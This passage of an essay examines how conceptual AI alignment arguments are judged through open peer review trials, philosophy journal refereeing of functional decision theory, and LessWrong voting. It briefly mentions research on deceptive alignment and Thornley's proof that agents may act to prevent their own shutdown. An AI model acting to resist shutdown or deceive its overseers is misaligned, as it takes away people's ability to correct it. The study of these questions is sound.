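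The final answer may not come until 2070, but some premises can be tested earlier. Progress in AI since 2021 has already made the lowest estimates for timelines look too low. If people do build the systems Carlsmith describes and nothing else changes, each reviewer's new probability of catastrophe is their overall figure divided by their estimate for timelines. The first anonymous reviewer's probability would rise only from 2.3% to 2.5%, but Wallace's would rise from 1.7% to 17%.

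## Open peer review and its measured effects

Open Philanthropy published the 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers without the reviewers' names, while ten of the twelve people who publicly reviewed Carlsmith's report signed their reviews. Both count as open peer review. In *What is open peer review?*, Ross-Hellauer (2017) collected 122 definitions of the term and found 22 combinations of seven features. A result about one feature may not hold for another, so this section covers four practices separately.

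| Practice | Intended benefit | How it should work | Main fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open identities: authors learn who reviewed them | Fairer, more careful reviews | Reviewers put their reputations at stake, and conflicts of interest become visible | Refusals, softer criticism, retaliation |
| Open reports: reviews appear beside the paper | Better-informed readers, credit for reviewers | Readers can see objections that the author never answered | Extra work for reviewers |
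| Open participation: anyone may comment before the decision | A wider range of knowledge | A good critic can turn up without the editor knowing them | Few comments, or unqualified ones |
| Comment after publication | Later correction of errors | People who use a paper notice what its reviewers missed | Authors and readers ignore the comments |

Most of the evidence concerns open identities and open reports. Ross-Hellauer and Horbach (2024), in *Additional experiments required*, reviewed 52 studies of these two practices published between 2017 and May 2022. They left out open participation because they found hardly any new evidence on it. Their summary of that work, *Lack of experimentation has stalled the debate on open peer review* (2024), estimates that 1% to 5% of journals had adopted either practice. They also found very few studies of whether open review improves papers.

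### Signed reviews

The best evidence on signing comes from three randomised trials at medical journals, all finished by the end of 2000. The first, *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999), used 125 papers submitted to the *BMJ*. Each paper went to two reviewers. The researchers chose one at random and asked for permission to reveal that reviewer's name to the author. Two editors and the author then rated both reviews from 1 to 5 on seven points, such as whether the reviewer had discussed the paper's originality and given evidence for criticisms. The raters didn't know which reviewer had agreed to be named.

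The *British Journal of Psychiatry* ran a similar trial in a more specialised field. Its editor wrote to 322 reviewers, and 245 agreed to take part. Over 18 months the journal randomly assigned 408 of their reviews to be signed or unsigned.

By the time of the third trial, reviewers at the *BMJ* routinely signed their reports to authors, so the trial tested the prospect of posting those reports online. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web*, analysed 471 papers with one reviewer each. They told about half of the reviewers that the signed report might appear on the journal's website if the paper was accepted.

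In this table, the more open group comes first in each pair.

| | *BMJ*, 1999 | *British Journal of Psychiatry*, 2000 | *BMJ*, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Signed v anonymous | Signed v anonymous | Signed and perhaps published v signed only |
| Editors' quality score | 3.09 v 3.06 | 3.35 v 3.14 | 3.40 v 3.36 |
| Time per review | No clear difference | 123 v 99 minutes | 182 v 157 minutes |
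| Reviewers who did not recommend rejection | 56% v 51% | 82% v 67% | 62% v 57% |

All three research teams had decided that a difference of 0.4 points in quality would matter to an editor. None found an improvement that large, and the confidence intervals exclude one, though only narrowly at the psychiatry journal. The intervals also exclude any loss in quality greater than 0.12 points.

However, the rating scale is a poor guide to conceptual work. Van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure accuracy, so a review can score well and still be wrong. They describe one earlier trial that did test accuracy, in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper. Reviewers assigned to sign their reviews were no better at finding its errors.

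Reviewers in the more open group were kinder to the paper in all three trials. The difference was clear only at the psychiatry journal, where 18% of signed reviews recommended rejection, against 33% of unsigned ones. The signers may have held back deserved criticism, or the anonymous reviewers may have been too harsh. Nobody had an independent measure of the papers' quality, so it is unclear which happened.

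Comparisons between journals are harder to interpret. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found that reports at a journal with open review scored about 5% higher than reports at a similar journal with anonymous reviewers. But at a third journal, which had used both systems, reports were equally good under each, according to the literature survey *The academic impact of Open Science*. The 5% gap may therefore be due to some other difference between the first two journals.

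### Refusals to review

In the 1999 trial, 35% (44) of the reviewers whom the *BMJ* asked to agree to be named declined to review, compared with 23% (29) of the others. Nine of the 44 said their main reason was opposition in principle to open review, which could account for more than half of the difference. The confidence interval for the difference is wide, running from almost no effect to 24 percentage points.

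The 2010 trial's much higher refusal rate, 55% of the reviewers approached, is sometimes cited but doesn't measure the effect of publishing reports. Reviewers accepted or refused before learning which group their paper was in, and the refusal rate was almost the same in both groups. The possibility of publication may have put some people off, but everyone approached faced that possibility, so the trial had no group to compare them with. The most common reason reviewers gave for refusing was being too busy.

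Refusals might do less damage if the people who refuse write worse reviews. At the psychiatry journal, people who declined to join the trial kept reviewing anonymously, and 57 of their reviews had an average quality score of 2.78, well below both groups in the trial. They may have been less interested in reviewing. A journal with hundreds of reviewers could probably manage without them, but an alignment journal might lose the only person able to check a proof, and an average quality score would not reveal that loss.

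### Published reports

Reviewers seem to mind having their reviews published much less when they can stay anonymous. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examines a pilot in which five Elsevier journals began publishing the reviews of accepted papers. Reviewers could not opt out of publication but could choose whether to add their names. The study covers 9,220 submissions and 18,525 reviews from before and during the pilot, and uses five similar journals outside the pilot for comparison.

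The share of invited reviewers who agreed to review fell from 43.6% before the pilot to 30.9% during it, but willingness was also falling at the comparison journals. After allowing for that trend, Bravo and colleagues found no significant overall effect on willingness to review, recommendations or speed. The journals weren't randomly assigned to the pilot, so this is weaker evidence of causation than a randomized trial would provide. The researchers also measured the tone of the reviews with software, which can't show whether the criticisms were good.

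Only 8.1% of reviewers agreed to publish their names, so Bravo and colleagues limit their favourable conclusion to cases where reviewers "are able to protect their anonymity".

Nature uses the same combination of public reports and optional names. Its sister journal *Nature Communications* began offering authors the option of publishing their reviewers' reports in 2016, and about 60% of published authors accepted, according to *Transparent peer review at Nature Communications is a clear success* (2016). Nature gave its own authors the option in 2020. Since June 2025, it has published reviewers' reports and authors' replies with every newly submitted research paper it accepts, as its publisher announced in *Transparent peer review (TPR) now standard for all newly submitted research papers* (2025). Reviewers remain anonymous unless they choose to be named.

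Many of Nature's reviewers were already willing to be named. About 80% of its papers had at least one named reviewer, according to Bio-IT World's *Nature Begins Publishing Peer Reviews* (2020). This is a share of papers, so it is not directly comparable with the 8.1% of reviewers at the Elsevier journals. If each paper had three reviewers who decided independently, about 42% of them would have to agree, because

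$$1-(1-0.42)^3\approx0.80.$$

That is still five times the Elsevier figure. One likely reason is that Nature had let reviewers choose to be named since 2016, four years before it published any reports. During those four years, readers could see who had reviewed a paper but not what they had criticised.

The studies of published reviewer reports mostly measure how reviewers behave, although much of the intended benefit is for readers. For example, outsiders could spot the contradiction between the two reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* only because Open Philanthropy had published both. But the *BMJ* and *Nature* publish reports only for papers they accept, so their readers never see the objections that led to a rejection. If another journal later accepts the same paper, its reviewers may have to find those objections again.

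### Comments that never arrive

Nature had tried a more radical change in 2006. From June to September it invited authors whose papers had passed the editors' first screening to post them online for public comment, while the usual anonymous review went ahead. Commenters had to sign. Campbell (2006), in *Report of Nature's peer review trial*, describes the results:

- Nature sent out 1,369 papers for review, and the authors of 71 (5%) agreed to post them.
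- Of the 71 papers, 33 received no comments.
- The other 38 received 92 comments, more than half of them on just eight papers.

The papers drew about 5,600 page views a week. Editors also approached specialists directly and emailed people who had signed up for alerts, but some editors said that getting comments was like "pulling teeth". Editors rated each comment from 1 (actively unhelpful) to 5 (influenced the decision beyond what the reviewers had contributed). No comment received a 5 and only four received a 4. The average was 2.6 for remarks on significance and context but 1.8 for technical value.

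Authors were a little more positive than editors. Ten of the 14 survey respondents who had received comments found them at least somewhat useful. Editors were judging whether the comments helped them decide, so both groups could be right.

One reader, David Schoppik, explained in a comment under the report why he had posted nothing during the experiment. He supported it, had read two of the neuroscience papers, and knew their authors well enough to criticise them openly. But he said a comment worth reading would have taken much longer than just reading the paper, and Nature hadn't said how much comments would count. He suggested giving a thorough public review the weight of two anonymous ones.

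Ross-Hellauer reports that only about one in five papers at *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics* receives a comment from the community, even though the journal has made public comment a regular stage of review. He also cites a mathematical model in which public reviewers are more accurate than a few experts only when there are more than 50 public reviewers. The most discussed paper in *Nature*'s trial received ten comments.

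Open participation can therefore supplement invited review but can't be relied on to replace it. One good comment may still be valuable, even if most papers attract none. Alignment researchers also already comment regularly on each other's work online, which most of Nature's readers didn't do in 2006.

### Juniors and retaliation

Critics of signing worry most about junior researchers, who may later need a job, a grant or a favourable review from the person they criticise. Aczel, Barwich and colleagues (2025) write in *The present and future of peer review* that the main argument against signed reviews is that reviewers may soften their criticism, particularly of powerful researchers. They also note that there have been few randomised trials of changes to peer review. Ross-Hellauer, Bouter and Horbach (2023) write in *Open peer review urgently requires evidence* that researchers have "barely"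 investigated whether junior reviewers hold back or suffer reprisals.

Bravo and colleagues offer one piece of indirect evidence. Reviewers with neither a doctorate nor a professor's title were slightly harsher than professors before the Elsevier pilot but more lenient during it. Most could still hide their names, so publishing the reports may have been enough to soften their recommendations. But people in this group also became more willing to review during the pilot. The new reviewers may have been more generous than the earlier ones, which could explain the shift even if no individual reviewer became more lenient. The group probably includes people who work outside universities as well as junior researchers.

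When signing is optional, signed reviews are a biased sample, because senior reviewers, men and people with favourable opinions of the paper are more likely to sign. Suppose half of all reviews are favourable, and 20% of favourable reviewers sign but only 5% of critical ones do. Then 80% of the signed reviews will be favourable, even though no reviewer has changed their opinion. A journal could reduce this bias by asking reviewers to decide whether to sign before they read the paper, but none of these studies tested that.

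Direct evidence of retaliation is scarce. The *BMJ* sent authors and reviewers a "yellow card" on which they could confidentially report harm from open review, and it received one report in nearly five years. This suggests that open hostility is rare, but reviewers often can't tell whether they missed a job or a grant because of something they wrote. Van Rooyen and colleagues point out that the *BMJ* draws on a very wide pool, which makes feuds less likely than in a small research community.

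### The OpenReview exposure

In November 2025, thousands of machine-learning reviewers lost their anonymity through a bug in OpenReview, a website many conferences use to manage reviewing. The bug let outsiders retrieve the hidden names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it on November 27, about an hour after ICLR's organisers heard of it. By then someone had collected details of more than 10,000 ICLR submissions, 45% of the total, and was circulating them online. The next morning the organisers found a user naming reviewers in public comments on 600 papers.

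ICLR (2025) reported attempts at collusion between authors and reviewers. Its organisers also found that third parties had harassed and intimidated reviewers and offered them bribes. Some people may have known about the bug since November 11, so the organisers could not tell which discussions were unaffected. They froze the discussions, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion period, and gave each paper a new area chair.

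ICLR normally publishes reviews anonymously, and the leak showed how quickly reviewers' identities can become public too. In a later retrospective, the organisers wrote that reviewers had felt pressure to change their scores. They banned members of the ICLR community who had taken part and rejected their submissions, although many cases came from outside that community. Other conferences suffered less. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect there as very minor, because reviewers had already finished nearly all their reviews.

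The incident is good evidence that some people will try to pressure reviewers if they learn the reviewers' names while a decision is pending, but it doesn't show how often signing reviews causes this. Nobody has published the share of exposed reviewers who were threatened, and the organisers discarded the scores that might have shown an effect. These reviewers had also written under a promise of anonymity, whereas people who expect to sign can choose their words accordingly or decline to review.

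The danger of naming reviewers also depends on when authors learn the names. In the 1999 trial, the *BMJ* planned to reveal them only when it told authors its decision, too late for pressure to change the outcome. At ICLR, authors could learn names while reviewers could still change their scores. A journal that wants signed reviews can avoid some of the danger by withholding names until the editor has decided.

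### When reviewers and authors know each other

None of these trials took place in a field like conceptual alignment, so applying their results to it is an inference. Van Rooyen and colleagues warned in 1999 that a small specialist journal might get different results from the *BMJ*'s. The psychiatry trial fits that warning, since the most specialised of the three reviewer groups showed the largest shift towards leniency. But it is a single trial, and a journal with 322 reviewers has a far larger pool than conceptual alignment.

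Signing should reveal less when anonymity is already weak. For example, if authors can identify a reviewer 60% of the time, signing removes only the remaining 40% of the reviewer's anonymity. Signing also prevents wrong guesses, which may lead an author to resent someone who never saw the paper. The studies don't estimate how often authors identify their reviewers. Ross-Hellauer reports the reverse: when journals hide *authors'* names, reviewers identify them in 26–46% of cases. Those figures don't come from a small field, where authors and reviewers can presumably identify each other more often.

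Being identified probably has worse consequences for reviewers in a small field. An alignment researcher who offends an author may later meet that person on a grant committee or at one of the few organisations that hire for this work, whereas a doctor reviewing for the *BMJ* may never meet the author again. Alignment authors might also guess who an anonymous reviewer is more often, which would make signing matter less. The *BMJ*'s 12-point rise in refusals could therefore be too high or too low for alignment.

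Even if signing raised refusals only as much as it did at the *BMJ*, the effect would matter more in a small field. If a paper has only ten suitable reviewers, the *BMJ*'s refusal rates imply that about 7.7 would agree to review anonymously and 6.5 would agree to sign. An editor could still easily get two reports for one paper, but would have more trouble by the tenth paper on the same subject, when asking the same few people again.

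The favourable results for published reports transfer less well than they first appear to. Bravo and colleagues' conclusion depends on reviewers being able to stay anonymous, which is harder when reports are published. Everybody in the field, not just the author, can then try to identify a reviewer from known opinions and favourite examples. A journal for conceptual work should therefore tell reviewers that leaving off their names may not conceal their identities.

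The reviews of Carlsmith's report are the closest evidence from the field. Soares and Thorstad signed their reviews and still disagreed bluntly with Carlsmith, though the economist declined to publish. But none of the reviewers was deciding whether Carlsmith could publish, and disagreeing about a probability is easier than telling a colleague that a paper isn't good enough. Open Philanthropy may also have chosen people who were comfortable with public argument.

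ICLR responded to the leak by giving every paper a new area chair, which it could do because it had many people who understood the work. That would be hard to copy in speculative alignment research. If someone pressured the only two competent reviewers of a conceptual paper, its editor might have no one to replace them.

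## How philosophy journals judge conceptual alignment arguments

Philosophy journals have long chosen among papers that report no experiments, so they are the nearest established model for judging conceptual alignment work. Their editors rely on a few anonymous referees per paper and reject most submissions.

### What a referee can check

A philosophy referee usually first asks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Philosophers call an argument "valid" if it does, which is not what "valid" means when applied to a reviewer's verdict. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, give three *necessary* conditions for deceptive alignment. A referee would notice that an AI system could meet all three without being deceptive, because necessary conditions needn't be sufficient.

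The referee then checks whether the premises are plausible, often by looking for a counterexample, an imagined case in which a premise leads to a conclusion that few people would accept. This works well for premises about what is rational or good, but badly for premises about what training does to a neural network, because imagination is a poor guide to that. The referee also checks whether the author has dealt with published objections, described rival views fairly and added something new.

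A referee can recommend a paper without believing its conclusion. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz wrote that failing to convince him was no reason to reject a paper, since published papers rarely convince him. He thinks a paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the literature and support its main claims with coherent arguments.

Significance is the hardest of these for outsiders to judge. The sociologist Michèle Lamont interviewed members of American panels that award research money across several disciplines for *How Professors Think* (2009). Panelists from other fields complained that philosophers didn't explain why their questions mattered and thought only other philosophers could judge their work. In 2016, one of MIRI's outside reviewers also had difficulty judging significance.

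Close scrutiny by specialists may also make authors timid. In *The deadly dangers of peer review*, Foster quotes the philosopher Michael Rosen's worry that authors end up defending "some tiny piece of ground" against their nearest colleagues and stop questioning basic assumptions. That would do serious harm in a field whose basic assumptions are still in dispute.

### The functional decision theory case

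Schwarz had refereed the paper he was writing about. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), both of MIRI, proposed a new theory of rational choice called FDT. One of its examples involves two transparent boxes. The left box holds $1,000. The right box holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both.

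Under causal decision theory (CDT), the most popular existing theory, you choose the act with the best consequences. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so you should take both, which always gets you $1,000 more than taking one. But people who take both rarely find the million. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, they average $11,000, while people who take one box average $990,000. Under FDT, you choose the output of your decision procedure that would have the best results, including its effect on what the predictor foresaw, so you should take one box.

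The paper had already been through one round of revision at a philosophy journal, which Schwarz doesn't name. He recommended major revisions and resubmission, but the editors rejected the paper. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his reports, but he made an exception because the authors were well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory had trouble gaining support among philosophers.

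Some of Schwarz's complaints are easy for others to check. The paper treated two questions as one: what would happen if you took one box, and what would happen if FDT *recommended* taking one box. If you can see that the right-hand box is empty, the natural answer to the first question is that you would get nothing. The predictor matters only to the second. Schwarz suggested using the second question throughout.

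That would make the theory clearer but leave a harder problem. According to the paper, what FDT recommends in a given situation is a mathematical fact. To compare the options, you therefore have to suppose that a mathematical truth is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from that, including that the box is both full and empty. Yudkowsky and Soares listed this as an open question, but they also claimed that a theorem supporting CDT could easily be adapted to FDT. Schwarz named conditions of the theorem that FDT appears to violate. He also pointed out that the paper didn't mention two similar earlier theories, by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier.

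Schwarz's strongest disagreement with functional decision theory (FDT) did not affect his recommendation. Suppose a blackmailer is about to ruin you and will stop if you pay $1. Under FDT, you should not pay, because people who don't pay are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz called such advice "insane", but he granted that neither side could prove its judgment from premises the other would accept.

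Defenders replied in the comments. One argued that Schwarz's counterexamples are impossible with a perfect predictor, and that with an imperfect one they are rarer than the cases where FDT does better. Schwarz answered that he had meant imperfect predictors. He thought a theory should do well across many decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, but said he couldn't prove this was the better test.

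The philosopher William MacAskill continued the argument in September 2019 with *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, posted on LessWrong, a forum where many of FDT's supporters write. In its best-known case, called Bomb, you must take one of two open boxes. Right costs $100. Left is free, but you can see that it contains a bomb that will burn you to death. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she expected you to take Right. Under FDT, you should take Left. MacAskill objected that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should simply take the better one.

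Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, had commented on a draft and replied again under the post. He would judge a *policy* by the probabilities that held before you saw the bomb. If dying is as bad for you as losing $D$ dollars, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of

$$10^{-24} \times D,$$

while a policy of taking Right always costs $100. Left is the better policy unless $D$ is greater than $10^{26}$. MacAskill is also right that, once you have seen the bomb, taking Left is much worse. They disagree about which of these comparisons determines the rational choice, and no calculation can settle that.

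Another commenter pointed out that the predictor works by simulating you, but the story doesn't specify whether the simulated you sees a bomb. If the simulated you doesn't see one, then when you see a bomb, you know the predictor has made a mistake, and even Demski's preferred theory recommends Right. An author could fix this ambiguity by adding a sentence to the example.

MacAskill also argued that FDT is too vague to apply. In his example, a predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't running your decision procedure, so FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, contrary to the intuition that motivated it. Demski replied that FDT was vague partly by design and that other theories have similar problems.

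By then a related paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), was on its way into a leading journal, the *Journal of Philosophy*. It gives new counterexamples to CDT and to its main rival, evidential decision theory, and offers FDT as a solution to both sets. The abstract of an author manuscript calls the counterexamples "fatal", but the published abstract doesn't. Levinstein, a philosopher, later reviewed Carlsmith's report.

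The second paper shows that philosophy journals weren't closed to the theory or to Soares. It doesn't show that the first journal made a mistake, because the second paper may have been better argued. It may also have benefited from a co-author who knew what philosophy referees expect, or from luckier referee assignments. Schwarz says the first paper failed mainly because it wasn't presented clearly and accurately enough, not because its authors were outsiders. He is hardly neutral, but the specific faults he identifies in his report support his explanation.

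The forum produced more replies than the journal, and some clarified the disagreement. But the forum had no way to close the discussion or make anyone revise a paper. In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* described the debate as having "landed at an impasse". That summer, one defender replied to a newer critique on LessWrong by arguing that many of the most accomplished philosophers now work partly in industry, and that a good number of them accept some version of FDT. Academic decision theorists could appeal to their own colleagues in the same way, so this argument mostly shifts the dispute to whose opinion counts.

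### Acceptance rates, waiting times and referees

The editors had good reason to be strict, because they could publish little of what they received. PJIP, a project that collects data on philosophy journals, found an average acceptance rate of 21.1% across 50 journals in its 2023–24 survey. *Ethics* was the most selective, accepting only 1.5% of submissions, while the *Philosophical Review* took 2.2% and *Philosophy and Public Affairs* took 3.3%. *The Journal of Philosophy* reports that it received 238 submissions between March and May 2024 and accepted four.

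Smaller journals have become more selective too. The European Journal of Analytic Philosophy accepted 61% of 42 submissions in 2021 but 16.3% of 88 in 2025. PJIP's *Philosophy Journal Statistics Pages* (2024) warns that comparisons between journals are rough, because some report median waiting times and others report averages.

At the *Journal of Philosophy*, a rejection without comments took 47 days on average and a rejection with comments took 127. At that average, three rejections in a row with comments would take more than a year. In authors' reports to the APA Journal Survey about the *European Journal of Philosophy*, only 44% of submissions received comments, and 25 of the 35 revised or conditionally accepted papers were eventually accepted. Authors choose whether to report, so these figures may not be typical.

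Finding referees accounts for some of the delay. Copeland and Marin (2024), in *It takes a village to write a really good paper*, cite the philosopher and editor Helen De Cruz, who wrote in 2022 that a search could take months and that many people never answered. One author told the APA Journal Survey that the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* had taken more than six months to find referees and nine to reach a verdict. Copeland and Marin blame the pressure to publish, and authors who quickly send a rejected paper elsewhere, sometimes without improving it. Some authors also submit unfinished work to get free comments, and each new submission can require more referees.

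Editors are also short of time. In a discussion under Daily Nous' *Philosophy's Journal Problem Captured in One Number?* (2025), an editor of the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* wrote that non-elite universities give academics less and less relief from teaching and administration for editorial work.

A high rejection rate doesn't show that a journal chooses papers well. *Academic journals, incentives, and the quality of peer review* (Zollman, García and Handfield, 2023) models journals that try to publish the best papers and journals that try to reject as many as possible. In the model, both kinds set very high standards even when their referees make many mistakes, and the journals that try to maximize rejections also benefit from attracting mediocre submissions.

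### The case for publishing first

Heesen and Bright (2021), in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, propose that authors put papers in an online archive whenever they think them ready, and that journals review them afterwards and collect the best. They examine the likely effects of this change on how efficiently researchers produce knowledge. They think that, wherever the evidence is good enough to judge, publishing first does at least as well as reviewing first. If so, nobody has to decide how much each effect matters.

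Review before publication delays papers, takes up researchers' time and gives a few editors great power over careers. Heesen and Bright would rather let researchers decide what to read and review. Their strongest premise is that the current system has these drawbacks, and the waiting times in philosophy support it. Rowbottom (2022), in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, objects that they leave out the burden of changing systems and the problems that a much larger number of published papers would cause.

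Heesen and Bright argue that peer review doesn't sort papers well. They cite low agreement among reviewers, and evidence that prestigious journals retract more papers and exaggerate effect sizes more. The second point has little bearing on philosophy papers, which rarely have effect sizes. The first is only partly right, since reviewers do catch many weak papers. Removing even a crude filter could do harm if it leaves readers with many more bad papers.

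**Its useful functions would survive.** Heesen and Bright expect researchers to keep giving feedback, because they would still be curious about each other's work and want to build on it. *Nature*'s 2006 trial drew few comments, which is a reason to doubt this. Heesen and Bright suggest that someone like an editor could solicit reviews of new papers, which would help but would also bring back the search for referees.

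**The remaining risks are too uncertain to justify keeping the present system.** Outsiders might lose a useful sign that at least one expert has approved a paper. Famous authors might also get even more of the attention, a worry Copeland and Marin share. Rowbottom adds that review before publication may help avoid bias. Heesen and Bright admit they can't rule out famous authors gaining more attention, but note that reviewers already favour prestigious authors.

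This last premise is the weakest, because an unknown effect could still harm little-known authors enough to outweigh the time saved. Heesen and Bright limit their conclusion to present evidence and call for more research. They also assume that authors have an archive to publish in, but arXiv's rule on position papers could keep out some conceptual alignment work.

### Would a larger crowd judge better?

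Heesen and Bright had treated the sorting of papers as neutral between the two systems. Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, argue that a crowd would sort them *better*. The Condorcet jury theorem shows that, under certain conditions, a majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. Suppose that three referees independently decide whether a paper is good, and each has a probability $p$ of being right. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

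$$p^3+3p^2(1-p).$$

If three referees judge independently and each is right with probability $p=0.6$, the majority is right with probability $0.216+0.432=0.648$, compared with 0.6 for one referee. Five referees would raise it to 0.683. But if each referee is right only 45% of the time, the majority of three is right only 42.5% of the time, and adding more referees lowers that further.

Arvan and colleagues' argument doesn't require researchers to spend more time reviewing. When a journal rejects a paper, the next journal normally commissions new reports without seeing the old ones. If all reports were public, they would accumulate. A version of the argument also applies to averages of numerical scores.

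The theorem assumes that there is a correct answer about whether a paper is good and that referees do better than chance on average. Arvan and colleagues argue that anyone who trusts journal review already accepts both assumptions. But referees who do better than chance on ordinary papers can still do worse than chance on unusual ones. Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, models a field whose established members favour work consistent with their own. In this model, the chance that a revolutionary idea gets published falls towards zero as the crowd grows. Arvan and colleagues expect biases in a broad crowd to cancel out, but this is less likely in a small field.

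The theorem also requires independence. Suppose that on half of all papers everybody simply follows one influential commenter, who is right 60% of the time, and on the other half everyone judges independently. Three reviewers then reach the right verdict 62.4% of the time. Even an enormous crowd can't exceed

$$0.5\times0.6+0.5\times1=0.80,$$

because on half the papers it is only repeating one person's opinion.

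Arvan and colleagues reply that reviewers can read each other's reviews and still be independent in the relevant sense, as long as they add some insight of their own. They also cite studies in which researchers predicted whether experiments would replicate, and markets, where people could see what others thought, did at least as well as private surveys. This is encouraging, but the replications eventually showed who was right, and speculative claims can't be tested that way.

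The FDT debate shows how independence could fail. Many supporters learned decision theory from the same forum, and many critics learned it from the same academic literature. Pooling their votes might mainly measure which group is larger. Arvan and colleagues would publish the average score from recognised experts alongside the average from everyone. Readers could take a large gap between the two as a warning of a dispute like this one, though they couldn't tell from it which side to believe.

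A crowd may also include weaker reviewers. Suppose that two specialists' scores each have an error variance of 1 and a third reviewer's has a variance of 4. The specialists' average has a variance of 0.50. A simple average of all three has a variance of $(1+1+4)/9\approx0.67$, which is worse. Giving each reviewer the ideal weight reduces it to

$$\frac{1}{1+1+\frac14}\approx0.44.$$

The third reviewer therefore helps only if somebody knows roughly how much to trust them. In *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) examine what happens when chairs decide how much weight to give each reviewer but may misjudge the reviewers' competence. In many of their simulations, adding reviewers helped more than adding chairs. They also note that the theorem's result for very large groups has little practical relevance to panels of a few people.

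How a journal combines verdicts can matter as much as how many it collects. The author who waited nine months for the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy* reported that it accepts only papers that *both* referees strongly recommend. If two independent referees are each right 60% of the time, they both approve 36% of good papers and 16% of bad ones. A majority of three such referees approves about 65% of good papers and 35% of bad ones. The strict rule produces a somewhat better selection but rejects nearly two-thirds of the good papers. That may suit a journal with little space, but rejection under this rule is weak evidence against an argument.

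### Alignment papers in philosophy journals

Philosophy journals have since published more work on AI risk. *Philosophical Studies*, a leading general journal, devoted a special issue to AI safety, with papers appearing in 2024 and 2025. It also published *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* by David Thorstad, who had given one of the lowest risk estimates among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. The journal has therefore published both sceptics and people who think the danger is serious.

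It also published Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, which proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. A philosophy referee trained in decision theory is well placed to check the proofs and ask whether a rational agent would meet the conditions, but may have no special knowledge of whether training tends to produce such agents.

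A special issue makes it easier to find suitable referees, because its guest editors usually know who works on the subject. But they may choose referees who share their view of what matters. Philosophy journals normally keep referees' names confidential, so readers can't tell whether a published alignment paper had a referee who understood machine learning. An editor could tell readers, without naming anyone, which parts of the argument the referees felt qualified to judge.

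## How online forums judge alignment arguments

Much of the public discussion of conceptual alignment work takes place on three related forums. LessWrong is for people interested in reasoning and AI. The Alignment Forum collects alignment posts by approved members, which also appear on LessWrong. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to find the most effective ways to do good. Forum readers can see objections to an argument and the author's replies, whereas readers of a philosophy journal rarely see what the referees thought. But journal readers at least know that the argument passed review, while forum readers usually can't tell whether anyone competent has checked the whole argument.

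### How posts get readers

A LessWrong staff member looks at each new user's first post or comment before it appears, according to *[New] Rejected Content Section*. Moderators publish what they reject, usually with a reason, so outsiders can check their decisions. Approval doesn't mean that a moderator found the argument sound.

Readers then vote the post up or down, and the running total is its karma. Users also earn karma, and votes from users with more karma count for more. Anyone can also cast a "strong" vote. Posts with a lot of recent karma stay near the top of the front page. On comments, LessWrong has separate votes for karma and agreement, so readers can upvote a useful objection they disagree with.

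Moderators sometimes correct for the votes by curating (featuring) posts they think deserve more readers. One moderator who curated a literature review explained that votes alone give people too little reason to write such reviews. On the EA Forum, staff can also move weak posts off the front page.

Karma measures how popular a post is, not how many people read it or how carefully anyone checks it. Popular posts stay visible for longer, so more people read them, but neither popularity nor a large readership guarantees careful checking. A thousand people can enjoy a clear and original post while each assumes that somebody else has tested its weakest premise.

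Very little evidence exists on what the votes predict. After LessWrong's first yearly review, which covered posts from 2018, one reader compared the posts' karma with their votes in the review. The correlation was 0.355, or 0.425 without one post that people had voted down because of its author. These figures probably understate the relationship, because the comparison included only nominated posts, most of which were already popular. But people also tend to vote for posts they have read, and are more likely to have read popular ones, which would raise the correlation regardless of the posts' quality. Many of the same people vote both times, so even a perfect correlation would show that the community's opinion is stable without showing that it is right.

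*What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?* compares the karma of only ten prize-winning posts with one evaluator's rough estimates of their impact, and its author calls the results very preliminary. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether votes on alignment posts predict citations or the ratings of independent experts.

### LessWrong's yearly review

LessWrong's main attempt to look past first impressions is a yearly vote on older posts. The announcement of the most recent completed round, *Are we full of bullshit?*, explains why the forum needs one. Most questions discussed there can't be settled by a simple experiment. Even when machine-learning experiments are possible, it is unclear how much the results reveal about the questions that motivated them. Someone should therefore check later whether the posts that excited readers still make sense.

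The review has three stages:

1. **Nomination.** Each December, established users start casting preliminary votes for posts from the previous calendar year. A post needs two positive votes to go on.
2. **Discussion.** For a month, people write reviews, which are special comments on what a post contributed or got wrong. A post needs at least one.
3. **Final voting.** The site makes voters at least skim the reviews before they finalise their votes. Moderators mostly follow the result when they choose posts for a permanent "Best of LessWrong" collection.

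Strong opinions cost more than mild ones. A vote of strength 1 costs one point, strength 4 costs 10 and strength 9 costs 45, which fits the formula

$$\text{cost}(n)=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}.$$

Each LessWrong voter has 500 points, enough for 11 votes of strength 9 or 50 votes of strength 4, so spreading the points out gives a voter about twice as much total influence. One user objected that 500 points are more than most people can use, which favours very active members. LessWrong then multiplies each vote by the voter's strong-vote power, which gives very active members a further advantage.

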